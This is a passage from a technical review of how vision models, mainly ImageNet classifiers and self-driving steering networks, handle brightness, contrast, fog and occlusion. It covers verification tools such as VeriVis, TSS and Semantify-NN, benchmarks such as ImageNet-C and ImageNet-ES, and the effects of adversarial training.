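Pei and colleagues tested fifteen systems. Six were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Five were commercial image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, which VeriVis could test because it needs only a system's outputs. The other four were steering networks, namely Rambo, which DeepTest also tested, and three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2. The twelve changes were brightness, contrast, a patch, two kinds of smoothing, erosion and dilation (which spread dark and bright areas respectively), rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection.

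For a classifier, a violation occurs when the top answer for the altered image is not among the top k answers for the original. The main experiments used k = 1, so any change of the top answer counted. For a steering network f, an image x and a change T with parameter c, the rule is

|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in the tested range

with t set to 0.1. Pei and colleagues don't give the unit. It would be 5.7 degrees if the angles are in radians, or 2.5 degrees on the scale that Tian and colleagues used for DeepTest.

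Both rules compare the model's answer with its own earlier answer rather than with the correct label, so "verified" means only that the answer is stable. For example, a classifier passes if it labels a dog as a cat at every brightness level, but it violates the rule if it switches to the correct label when the image gets brighter.

The table gives the average number of violations per photograph, as a range across the systems in each group. Each average comes from only ten photographs.

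| Change | Settings checked per photograph | ImageNet classifiers | Steering networks | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, −100 to 100 | 200 | 22 to 43 | 36 to 90 | 25 to 101 |
| Contrast, gain 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 3,219 to 8,596 | 5,769 to 18,452 | not tested |
| Patch, all positions | 6,400 to 67,081, by image size | 1,657 to 5,254 | 65 to 2,531 | 76 to 188 |

The raw totals mostly reflect how many settings there were to try, so shares are easier to compare. The classifiers changed their answer at 11% to 22% of the brightness settings and 10% to 26% of the contrast settings. The steering networks did so at 18% to 45% of the brightness settings and 18% to 57% of the contrast settings. Some of the errors were large. After a brightness change, Rambo went from steering almost straight ahead to steering 25 degrees right. A patch changed the steering of one of the DAVE-2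 networks from 4 degrees right to 44 degrees right.

The patch results are hard to compare across models because the patch covers more of some models' images than others. Pei and colleagues don't state the patch size, but the numbers of positions they report fit a square 40 pixels wide for the classifiers and 20 pixels wide for the steering networks. A 20-pixel square covers 4% of the DAVE-2 networks' 100×100 images and 0.8% of Rambo's larger ones. Rambo failed at 0.2% of positions and the DAVE-2 networks at 8% to 40%, and at least some of that gap must come from this difference in coverage.

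Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis verified an average of 31.7% of test images, meaning that no setting produced a violation. This figure averages four results for one classifier, MobileNet, on 100,000 images. The four changes were median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, so the figure does not measure performance under changed lighting or blocked views.

Pei and colleagues trained VGG-16 further on images that had caused violations. This reduced the number of violations on ten test photographs by up to 60%, even when the training images came from other photographs. As with DeepTest's fog, the same program altered both the training and test images.

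### Combined changes

Pei and colleagues also combined smoothing, brightness and translation when testing MobileNet, and found more violations than the product of the separate counts. They conclude that combining changes produces new violations, beyond combinations of the old ones, and that testers should check combinations as well as single changes.

The advice is sensible, but the product is a very low threshold. MobileNet failed on average at 3.7 of 9 smoothing settings and 23.2 of 200 brightness settings. The product, about 86, is the number of pairs in which both settings cause a failure on their own. If a pair fails whenever either of its settings does, about 860 of the 1,800 pairs fail, ten times the product, without any new weakness. One would have to count failures among the other 940 or so pairs to show that two settings that are harmless alone, such as a dim image and a slight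 blur, can cause an error together.

### What the 64.8 figure compares

The paper's best-known result is that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times more violations than "existing gradient-based methods". For this comparison, Pei and colleagues restricted DeepXplore's gradient search to changes in overall brightness and gave it the same range and thresholds as VeriVis, so both programs searched for violations among the same 200 or so images. The experiment did not test whether brightness changes expose more errors than pixel-level attacks do.

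The figure therefore compares search methods, and even as that comparison it is hard to interpret. DeepXplore moves on to the next photograph as soon as it finds a failure. Pei and colleagues don't say whether the gradient search in this experiment did the same. If it did, it could record at most one violation per photograph, while VeriVis recorded every one. The models that the researchers ran themselves had 22 to 90 brightness violations per photograph, so a ratio of 65 could arise even if the gradient search found a failure in every photograph that had one. A more useful number would be the share of photographs in which VeriVis found a violation and the gradient search found none.

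The brightness results in the same paper are a better argument for exhaustive checking. Violations from smoothing followed a threshold, and in one example the answer was wrong at nearly every strength above a certain point. With brightness, Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern, and settings that caused a failure lay between settings that did not. A tester who tries five severity levels, or who darkens an image until the model first fails, can miss such scattered failures. Checking all 200 settings took about 5 seconds per photograph on VGG-19, so there is little reason to sample them.

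### Proofs over continuous ranges

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that continuous changes such as brightness or rotation can't be enumerated. An attacker who finds no failure at 30 degrees or at 30.00009 degrees can't rule out a failure at an angle in between. VeriVis avoids this problem by rounding the altered image to whole pixel values, as ordinary image files do. The objection still applies when software alters an image and passes the unrounded values straight to the network.

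Their own method, Semantify-NN, covers a whole interval at once by making the change part of the network. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, a brightness change b and a contrast change c give

new value = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1)

The outer functions clip the result to the range of valid pixel values. Many networks use units that output max(z, 0), and two of these can do the clipping, because max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0) equals z when z is between 0 and 1, 0 when z is lower, and 1 when z is higher. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore add the formula as an extra layer in front of the classifier. The enlarged network has two inputs, b and c, instead of thousands of pixels.

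A standard verifier then computes bounds on every class's score over an interval of b and c by replacing each nonlinear function with straight lines above and below it. If the lower bound for the original answer is above the upper bound for every other class, no setting in the interval can change the answer. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces makes the lines fit more closely.

The extra layer lets the verifier guarantee much larger lightness changes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the answer was stable for changes of up to 0.244 on average, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A grid search found actual failures at 0.263, which left only a small range undecided. When they translated the same lightness changes into separate limits for each pixel, the verifier could guarantee stability only up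 to 0.001. Such limits also allow every pattern of computed noise of the same size, so the proof has to cover all of those patterns too.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies the same idea to aviation. It adds a single input for brightness and can also let each pixel vary slightly, so one guarantee covers a brightness change combined with noise.

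DeepG, another method, encloses all the altered images in a region with flat sides. It then passes the region to a verifier called DeepPoly, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains. The region also contains images that the change can't produce, and if the model fails on one of those, DeepG can't prove that the model handles the altered images correctly.

### A certificate for ImageNet

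Neither approach had produced useful brightness guarantees for large photographs when *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) used random sampling instead. TSS certifies a smoothed classifier, which runs the original classifier on many copies of the photograph, each with a random brightness shift, and gives the most frequent answer.

Suppose the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If someone brightens the photograph by b, the smoothed classifier draws its copies from the same distribution moved by b. For a small b the two distributions overlap so much that the winning answer can't lose its lead. This holds as long as

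|b| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the copies, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. For example, let σ be 0.4 and let the guarantee extend to shifts of 0.4. If one rival takes all the copies that the winner does not, the winner needs more than 84% of them.

With this σ, Li and colleagues certified correct answers on 70.0% of 500 ImageNet photographs for every brightness shift up to 40% of the pixel range. The smoothed classifier was right on 72.2% of unaltered photographs, so the guarantee covered nearly all the photographs it classified correctly. An undefended classifier was right on 74.4% of unaltered photographs, but on 18.4% when an attacker could choose the shift. When contrast could also change by 40%, TSS certified 61.4%, and the undefended classifier got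 none right under attack.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and certifying one photograph took 100,000 runs of the original classifier. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the shares p_A and p_B are estimated from a sample.

For real cameras, the most serious limitation of the TSS proof is that it ignores clipping. The proof assumes that two successive brightness shifts are equivalent to a single shift by their sum. If a pixel at 0.8 is brightened by 0.4 and a random copy then darkens it by 0.4, it should return to 0.8. But a stored image can't go above 1, so the pixel is clipped to 1 and ends at 0.6. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover images with saturated pixels, and brightening by 0.4 saturates every pixel that began above 0.6.

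### Patches between pixels

For blocked views, Mohapatra and colleagues enumerated patch positions, as VeriVis does. On average, their traffic-sign network tolerated square patches no more than about 2.7 pixels wide. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also allows positions between pixels, where the patch covers some pixels only partly. When a black patch sits halfway between two columns, a half-covered pixel with a value of 0.6 falls to 0.3 instead of 0. Like Semantify-NN, OccRob writes the patch as extra layers in front of the network. Given enough time, its solver either proves that no position changes the network's answer or returns a position that does.

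OccRob is hard to scale to large networks. Guo and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become extremely slow as networks grow. Their networks had between 70 and 1,300 units, far fewer than the classifiers that VeriVis tested. For one traffic-sign network with 343 units, OccRob proved 13 of 21 images safe from the mildest 2×2 patches and only 2 of 21 from the strongest 5×5 patches.

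In these tests, each pixel under the patch could change independently, by up to 0.05 in the mildest case and 0.4 in the strongest, so the patch is more like DeepXplore's computed rectangle than a speck of mud. OccRob can also check single-colour patches, and Guo and colleagues report running times for those.

Work on larger models has gone furthest with geometric changes. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for the worst combination of changes such as rotation and scaling on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, a newer network design. Models with more parameters tended to resist these changes better. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), of Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, improve on DeepG's approach and run it on graphics processors. Their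 tool, Super-DeepG, certifies robustness to small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of scale, but not to changes in lighting.

### One photograph and one formula

Each of these guarantees holds only for the photograph that was checked. VeriVis needed 5 seconds to check the brightness of one image on VGG-19, and a camera recording 30 frames a second would take 150 new images in that time. Developers can certify a sample of frames before they release a model, but a car's camera will later record different frames, which those proofs don't cover.

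A guarantee also covers only the changes that its formula can produce. A proof for every uniform brightness shift doesn't cover a photograph taken in half the light. Adding contrast to the formula covers that case, but not sensor noise or glare that is stronger on one side of the image. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) widens the range by certifying changes that a generative model can make, including weather filters. The guarantee then depends on how well that model imitates weather.

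Li and colleagues measured how far protection against image changes defined by one set of formulas carries over to other changes. They tested a model with guarantees for blur, translation, brightness and contrast on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with preset corruptions such as fog, snow and frost. At the highest severity, it classified 21.9% of the images correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model. A model trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images, reached 25.7%, but TSS could certify none of its answers.

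## Image classifiers under simulated and photographed lighting changes

To compare whole models, rather than check single photographs as VeriVis does, researchers usually apply the same preset corruptions to thousands of photographs and count each model's errors. The standard collection for this is ImageNet-C, in which software altered every image. Li and colleagues tested TSS on it. In 2024 and 2025, a group led from Seoul National University instead photographed pictures under real lamps, so we can check whether models that cope with simulated changes also cope with real ones.

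### Fifteen corruptions and one score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these corruptions because they want to test how a model handles changes it wasn't trained on. They supply four other corruptions for tuning, including rain or mud spattered on the lens.

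The score for one corruption c is the corruption error:

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) ÷ (A_1,c + A_2,c + A_3,c + A_4,c + A_5,c)

E_s,c is the share of photographs that the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is the same share for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 scores.

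Suppose a model gets 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 60% of foggy photographs wrong as the fog thickens, for a total of 220. AlexNet's errors on fog average 81.9%, which makes 409.5 over the five levels. The model's corruption error for fog is 220 ÷ 409.5, or about 54%, meaning that it makes about 54% as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its own average error rate is 44%.

A model can lower its mCE just by getting better at clear photographs, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative score, which first subtracts the error rate on clear photographs. If the model above gets 24% of those wrong, fog adds a total of 100 percentage points to its five error rates. AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong, and fog adds 192 points to its total. The model's relative score for fog is therefore 100 ÷ 192, or 52%.

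Progress up to 2019 looked very different on the two scores. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative score was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

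### Brightness, fog and contrast against noise and blur

Multiplying a model's corruption error by AlexNet's average error recovers its actual error rate. The table does this for ResNet-50.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | | 24% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 61% |
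| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% |

Brightness was by far the easiest of the 15 corruptions for ResNet-50, adding only about 8 points to its error on clear photographs. Contrast was about as hard as the milder blurs, and noise was harder still. ResNet-50 improved most on AlexNet for brightness, fog and contrast, with relative scores of 62%, 79% and 89%, compared with 104% to 107% for the three kinds of noise. So the conclusion that robustness had barely changed does not hold for brightness, fog and contrast.

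These results don't show that changed lighting is harmless. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the severity levels, and a level 3 change in brightness isn't necessarily as strong as level 3 noise. Testing a wider range of brightness could change the order in the table.

The simulations also leave out much of the physics. The fog is a random cloud-like texture generated by the diamond-square algorithm, and it does not vary with distance. Brightness and shot noise are separate corruptions, so no image combines darkness with noise as *DarkQA*'s images do.

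### Photographs taken in a dark room

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on the screen and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on and off. For each of the 1,000 test pictures, the camera took five shots on auto exposure and 27 on manual settings under each lighting condition. The 27 settings combine three values each of ISO (the camera's gain), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

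The manual settings can change the amount of light reaching the sensor by a factor of about 2,500. A shutter speed of 1/4 second lets in 250 times as much light as 1/1000 second, and the widest aperture lets in about ten times as much as the narrowest. The gain can then multiply the signal by up to 64. Some photographs lost the features anyone would need to recognise the picture.

A standard ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly, but only 50.2% of the photographs on manual settings and 32.2% of those on auto exposure. The accuracy of the best of the eleven models, DINOv2-g (released in 2023, 1.1 billion parameters), fell from 94.7% to 79.6% on manual settings and 84.3% on auto exposure.

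Most of these models did worse with auto exposure than on average over a range of settings, even though auto exposure is supposed to produce a good picture and some of those settings were nearly hopeless. Baek and colleagues explain that camera makers tune auto exposure for people, not for models. The screen may also be part of the reason, because a camera that adjusts its exposure to a dark room can easily overexpose a bright screen. When the researchers later photographed printed pictures, every model did better with auto exposure than with a random setting.

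The lamps affected accuracy much less than the camera settings did. On auto exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points. With fixed manual settings, the difference reached 18.2 points. Since a screen supplies its own light, lamps can't dim the picture or cast shadows across it as they would with a real object. ImageNet-ES therefore mainly tests exposure, and tests lighting only slightly. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using real objects or prints.

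### Letting the model choose the exposure

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions, where the group's earlier work had photographed a screen with the lights either on or off. This produced another 192,000 images, called ImageNet-ES Diverse. They also proposed a remedy, Lens, which leaves the model unchanged. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the model classifies every shot, and Lens keeps the shot classified with the highest confidence.

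The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 33.6 | 55.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 85.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6 | 74.5 | 90.6 | 44.5 | 72.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 82.9 |
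| Average of all 12 models | 90.7 | 59.8 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 59.8 |

Every model did much worse on photographs of prints than on photographs of a screen. Even DINOv2-g, which classified almost 95% of the original images correctly, misclassified more than a third of the prints photographed with auto exposure. Choosing the exposure recovered much of this loss. On the screen photographs, EfficientNet-B3 (12 million parameters) with Lens did better than a 632-million-parameter model with auto exposure.

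Lens fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. An ideal selector, which is given the right answer and picks a shot the model classifies correctly whenever there is one, averaged 77.3% on the prints, 17.5 points more than Lens. This overstates what is achievable, because with 27 shots a model will sometimes be right by luck. On the screen photographs, the ideal selector averaged 95.4%, which is higher than the models scored on the originals.

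Capture time is another problem, since taking all 27 shots needs 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 67 metres. Baek and colleagues report that 18 shots with short exposures take 0.16 seconds and maintain accuracy. This was true for images on the screen, but on the prints the accuracy of the small network EfficientNet-B0 dropped from 39.6% to 31.4%, still well above the 19.9% it reached with auto exposure.

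*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing a stored image can make up for poor exposure. The tests used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and seven methods that adapt it to each test image. Adding copies of the auto-exposed photograph with altered brightness, hue and saturation made all seven methods worse on the screen photographs, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and made a difference of less than one point on the prints. The paper's own method uses real exposures, keeps those whose internal features most resemble those of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and combines their predictions by voting. It reached 87.9% on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints, while the best method that used only auto exposure reached 58.2% and 41.7%.

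This is unsurprising given what saturation and noise do to an image, but the experiment was about repairing bad photographs. It is weaker evidence about tests, which start with a good photograph and remove information from it. Software can do that fairly well.

### Black patches and real objects

Tests of blocked views also come in simulated and real versions. The simplest simulation blacks out parts of the image. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021) divided each photograph into a 14×14 grid and removed some of the 196 patches. According to *MixPro* (2023), the tester sets the removed patches to zero and chooses them either at random, from the main object, or from the background. To find the object's patches, the tester uses a separate model's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that model weighs most. DeiT, a family of vision transformers, lost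 less accuracy than ResNet-50 as more patches were removed.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, used real obstructions. They cut 88,000 images of animals and other objects from videos in which people had already labelled how much of each object was hidden. They trained the models only on unobstructed objects, then compared their performance with that of 20 people on a set of 552 images.

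| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer), best version | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The best transformer came close to human accuracy. Each column is based on only 184 images, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. Kassaw and colleagues also note that all the models lost accuracy at about the same rate on the full test set. The transformers' lead on images with real obstructions came mostly from their higher accuracy on unobstructed images. In Naseer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the transformers seemed especially resistant to missing patches.

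One reason the two tests could disagree is that removing patches at random leaves pieces visible all over the object. If a dog's head covers ten patches and the tester removes half of all patches at random, the chance that the whole head disappears is less than one in a thousand. A real obstruction such as a sofa can easily hide the head and leave only the back legs visible.

The patch grid may also favour transformers. A typical vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, and Kassaw and colleagues note that the removed squares coincide with these patches. Each remaining patch is therefore intact. ResNet-50 has no such grid, so it mixes the edges of the black squares with the picture around them.

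Real obstructions are also often recognisable objects themselves. When a cat is partly hidden by another cat or a suitcase, the model has to ignore a second object, which it doesn't have to do with a black square. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) concluded from tests on people and models that the ability to handle constant masks doesn't entail robustness to real occlusion. CompositionalNet, which was designed to withstand occlusion, may be an example. It had beaten ordinary networks on vehicles with mostly artificial obstructions, but it came last on the images of Kassaw and colleagues, who suspect that the greater variety of scenes and objects was the cause.

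Models ranked in much the same order under artificial obstructions as under real ones. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 models under real obstructions and under five artificial kinds: white, black, textured and noisy boxes, and objects pasted in from other photographs. No two rankings were identical, but most models moved by only one or two places. They measured agreement with the Friedman statistic, which would be 78 for six identical rankings. It was 71.0 for objects up to half hidden and 65.5 for objects more than half hidden.

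This supports using black boxes, which are easy to generate, to find the better of two very different models. But five of the six rankings came from artificial obstructions, so the statistic mostly measures agreement among the artificial ones. Similar rankings also don't imply similar accuracy. Diffuse obstructions, such as fences and leaves with the object visible through the gaps, reduced the models' accuracy far more than people's, especially for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

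### How severe may a fair test be?

ResNet-50 has a 50% error rate averaged over ImageNet-ES's 27 settings. Some of the images contain no usable information, so it is hard to say how much of that error a better model could avoid.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise, it shouldn't affect what the model recognises either. To find how much change people can tolerate, they ran experiments in which about 2,000 people had to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including brightness, contrast, frost and noise.

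They don't state the limits as brightness settings, because the same setting can have opposite effects. More brightness helps in a dark photograph and hurts in one that is already bright. They measure how much visible information the change destroys:

visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. The visual change counts as 0 if people can't see it or if it improves the image. For frost, the experiments gave an accuracy limit of 0.84 on visual change, so a classifier should be as accurate on all frosted images up to that limit as on clear ones. A separate requirement, that the model's answers stay the same, extends to 0.91 and needs no correct labels. Hu and colleagues applied such requirements to 13 classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

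This is a better basis for a test than five arbitrary severity levels, but the limits depend on the task. People can recognise a car from its outline, but they would probably fail much earlier if they had to read its number plate, so anyone who wants limits for pedestrians or road signs has to repeat the experiment. VIF suits changes that weaken the image or add noise, but it is less clear that it suits objects that hide part of the scene.

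Human vision is a reasonable minimum standard for models, but models don't always fail on the same images as people. Baek and colleagues show examples in which Lens chose shots so dark or bright that people might struggle to see the details. Under three of the lighting conditions, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 63.9% to 66.5% of the shots Lens chose, but only 20% to 48.6% of shots taken with auto-exposure or at a setting chosen to suit people. The researchers judged human performance from examples, without an experiment, so it isn't clear how many of the images people would have failed to recognise. Hu and colleagues' requirements should catch the model's failures on the clearer shots.

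### Do gains on simulated changes carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) compared how models performed on synthetic changes and on natural ones, meaning unedited photographs that differ from the training images. Scores on the synthetic changes were "at most weakly predictive" of scores on the natural ones. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural changes.

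*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) is more optimistic. It accepts that scores on the traditional corruptions may not track natural robustness, but attributes this partly to which corruptions were chosen. The paper presents a method for choosing corruptions, and the resulting sets predicted natural robustness better than existing synthetic benchmarks did. However, the new sets could still be poor predictors if the existing benchmarks predict very little.

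Neither result is specifically about lighting, since natural photographs can differ in many other ways. In the more relevant ImageNet-ES experiments, Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a little further on a small set of pictures, varied the pictures in different ways, and tested each resulting model on both kinds of image. Besides AugMix, they used DeepAugment, another strong method of altering training images.

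| Changes to the training pictures | Correct on ImageNet-C | Correct on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the pictures photographed in the dark room | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Everything together | 57.9% | 53.7% |

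AugMix and DeepAugment raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points but lowered the ImageNet-ES score by 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet-C would have chosen a version that was no better on the camera photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on photographs from the dark room raised the ImageNet-ES score by 6.2 points but hardly changed the ImageNet-C score.

The loss of 1.3 points is small for a test built from only 1,000 original pictures, so I would not read much into it. The lack of improvement matters more. This may be partly because the ImageNet-C score averages all 15 corruptions, most of which have little to do with exposure. If AugMix and DeepAugment mainly helped with noise and blur, there was no reason to expect better results in the dark room. The gain from the dark-room photographs is easy to explain because the same apparatus produced the training and test images.

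The result for another ResNet-50 in the same paper suggests the opposite. Its developers had trained it from the start with AugMix and DeepAugment, on a larger version of ImageNet, and it classified 53.3% of the auto-exposed photographs correctly, compared with 32.2% for the standard ResNet-50. The extra data and the altered images could each have caused the improvement, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

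Comparing two models of almost the same size suggests that training data matters a great deal. SwinV2-B has 88 million parameters and was trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while DINOv2-b has 90 million and was trained on a curated collection of 142 million images. They are 1.7 points apart on the original pictures, but DINOv2-b leads by 14.5 points on the auto-exposed screen photographs and by 13.7 on the prints. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding about diverse data, although the two models also differ in design and training method.

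These comparisons are better evidence about training than about rankings. Baek and colleagues did not report ImageNet-C scores for the models they ranked on ImageNet-ES, so their results don't show whether ImageNet-C would have put those models in the same order. Accuracy on the original, clear pictures would have given a different order, since SwinV2-B beats EfficientNet-B3 by 3.8 points on them but trails it by 2 points on the auto-exposed screen photographs.

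## Models trained against pixel-level attacks, tested under changed light and blocked views

AugMix and dark-room photographs prepare a model for visible changes to its images, while adversarial training prepares it for computed changes too small to see. Researchers who have tested adversarially trained models on ordinary image changes disagree about whether the training helps, makes no difference or does harm.

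The studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Adversarial training usually makes a network much more accurate on images with noise and several kinds of blur, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Whether it appears to help overall therefore depends on how many corruptions of each kind a study includes in its average.

### Better with noise, worse in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the Wide ResNet network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. The paper followed up results by Ford and colleagues, who used a perturbation budget of 8/255, according to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021). The table shows the percentage of correct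 answers, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 |
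| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 |

Adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on clear photographs by 9 points, which is enough to explain its lower accuracy when brightness or contrast changed. Changing the brightness lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only another 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary network. Fog lowered it by another 14.6 points, compared with 6.3, so adversarial training did make the network more fragile in fog.

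The contrast result is less certain. Yin and colleagues also cite a much larger fall, reported by Ford and colleagues, from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe level. The 85.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where the ordinary network averages only 82.3% over all five levels. The later studies also found clear losses on contrast.

Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the mean corruption error, another standard summary of these results, worsened from 100 to 108. Yin and colleagues use the ordinary network instead of AlexNet as the baseline for this score, so an increase counts for more where the ordinary network made few errors. The error rate became more than 2.5 times as high for both brightness (from 5.1% to 13.0%) and fog (from 10.0% to 27.4%).

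### Coarse and fine patterns

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across an image. A sky that gradually darkens from the horizon upwards is low-frequency, and the texture of grass or fur is high-frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from ones as wide as the image down to stripes a pixel or two wide, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each.

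Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, which carry coarse patterns. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mainly change the coarse patterns.

Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail, including detail that people can barely see. When Yin and colleagues removed everything but the fine detail from ImageNet pictures, networks trained on the filtered pictures still classified more than half of them correctly. They hypothesize that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. If so, it should help with noise and blur, which spoil fine detail, but hurt performance in fog, which spoils coarse patterns.

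To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 photographs, always at the same Euclidean size, and counted the errors. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

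Experiments with filters are better evidence for the explanation because they involve no attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail. Its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% with Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% with shot noise. It fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes. On ImageNet, they also tried a filter that removes the coarsest patterns, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under contrast changes.

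*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports results for a training method that controls which frequencies a network responds to. Networks that relied on low frequencies performed best on blurred images. Robustness to weather and digital corruptions, which include contrast changes, seemed to require sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, training on coarse noise should help in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse patterns, because coarse patterns carry most of a photograph's content.

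### When gains and losses cancel out

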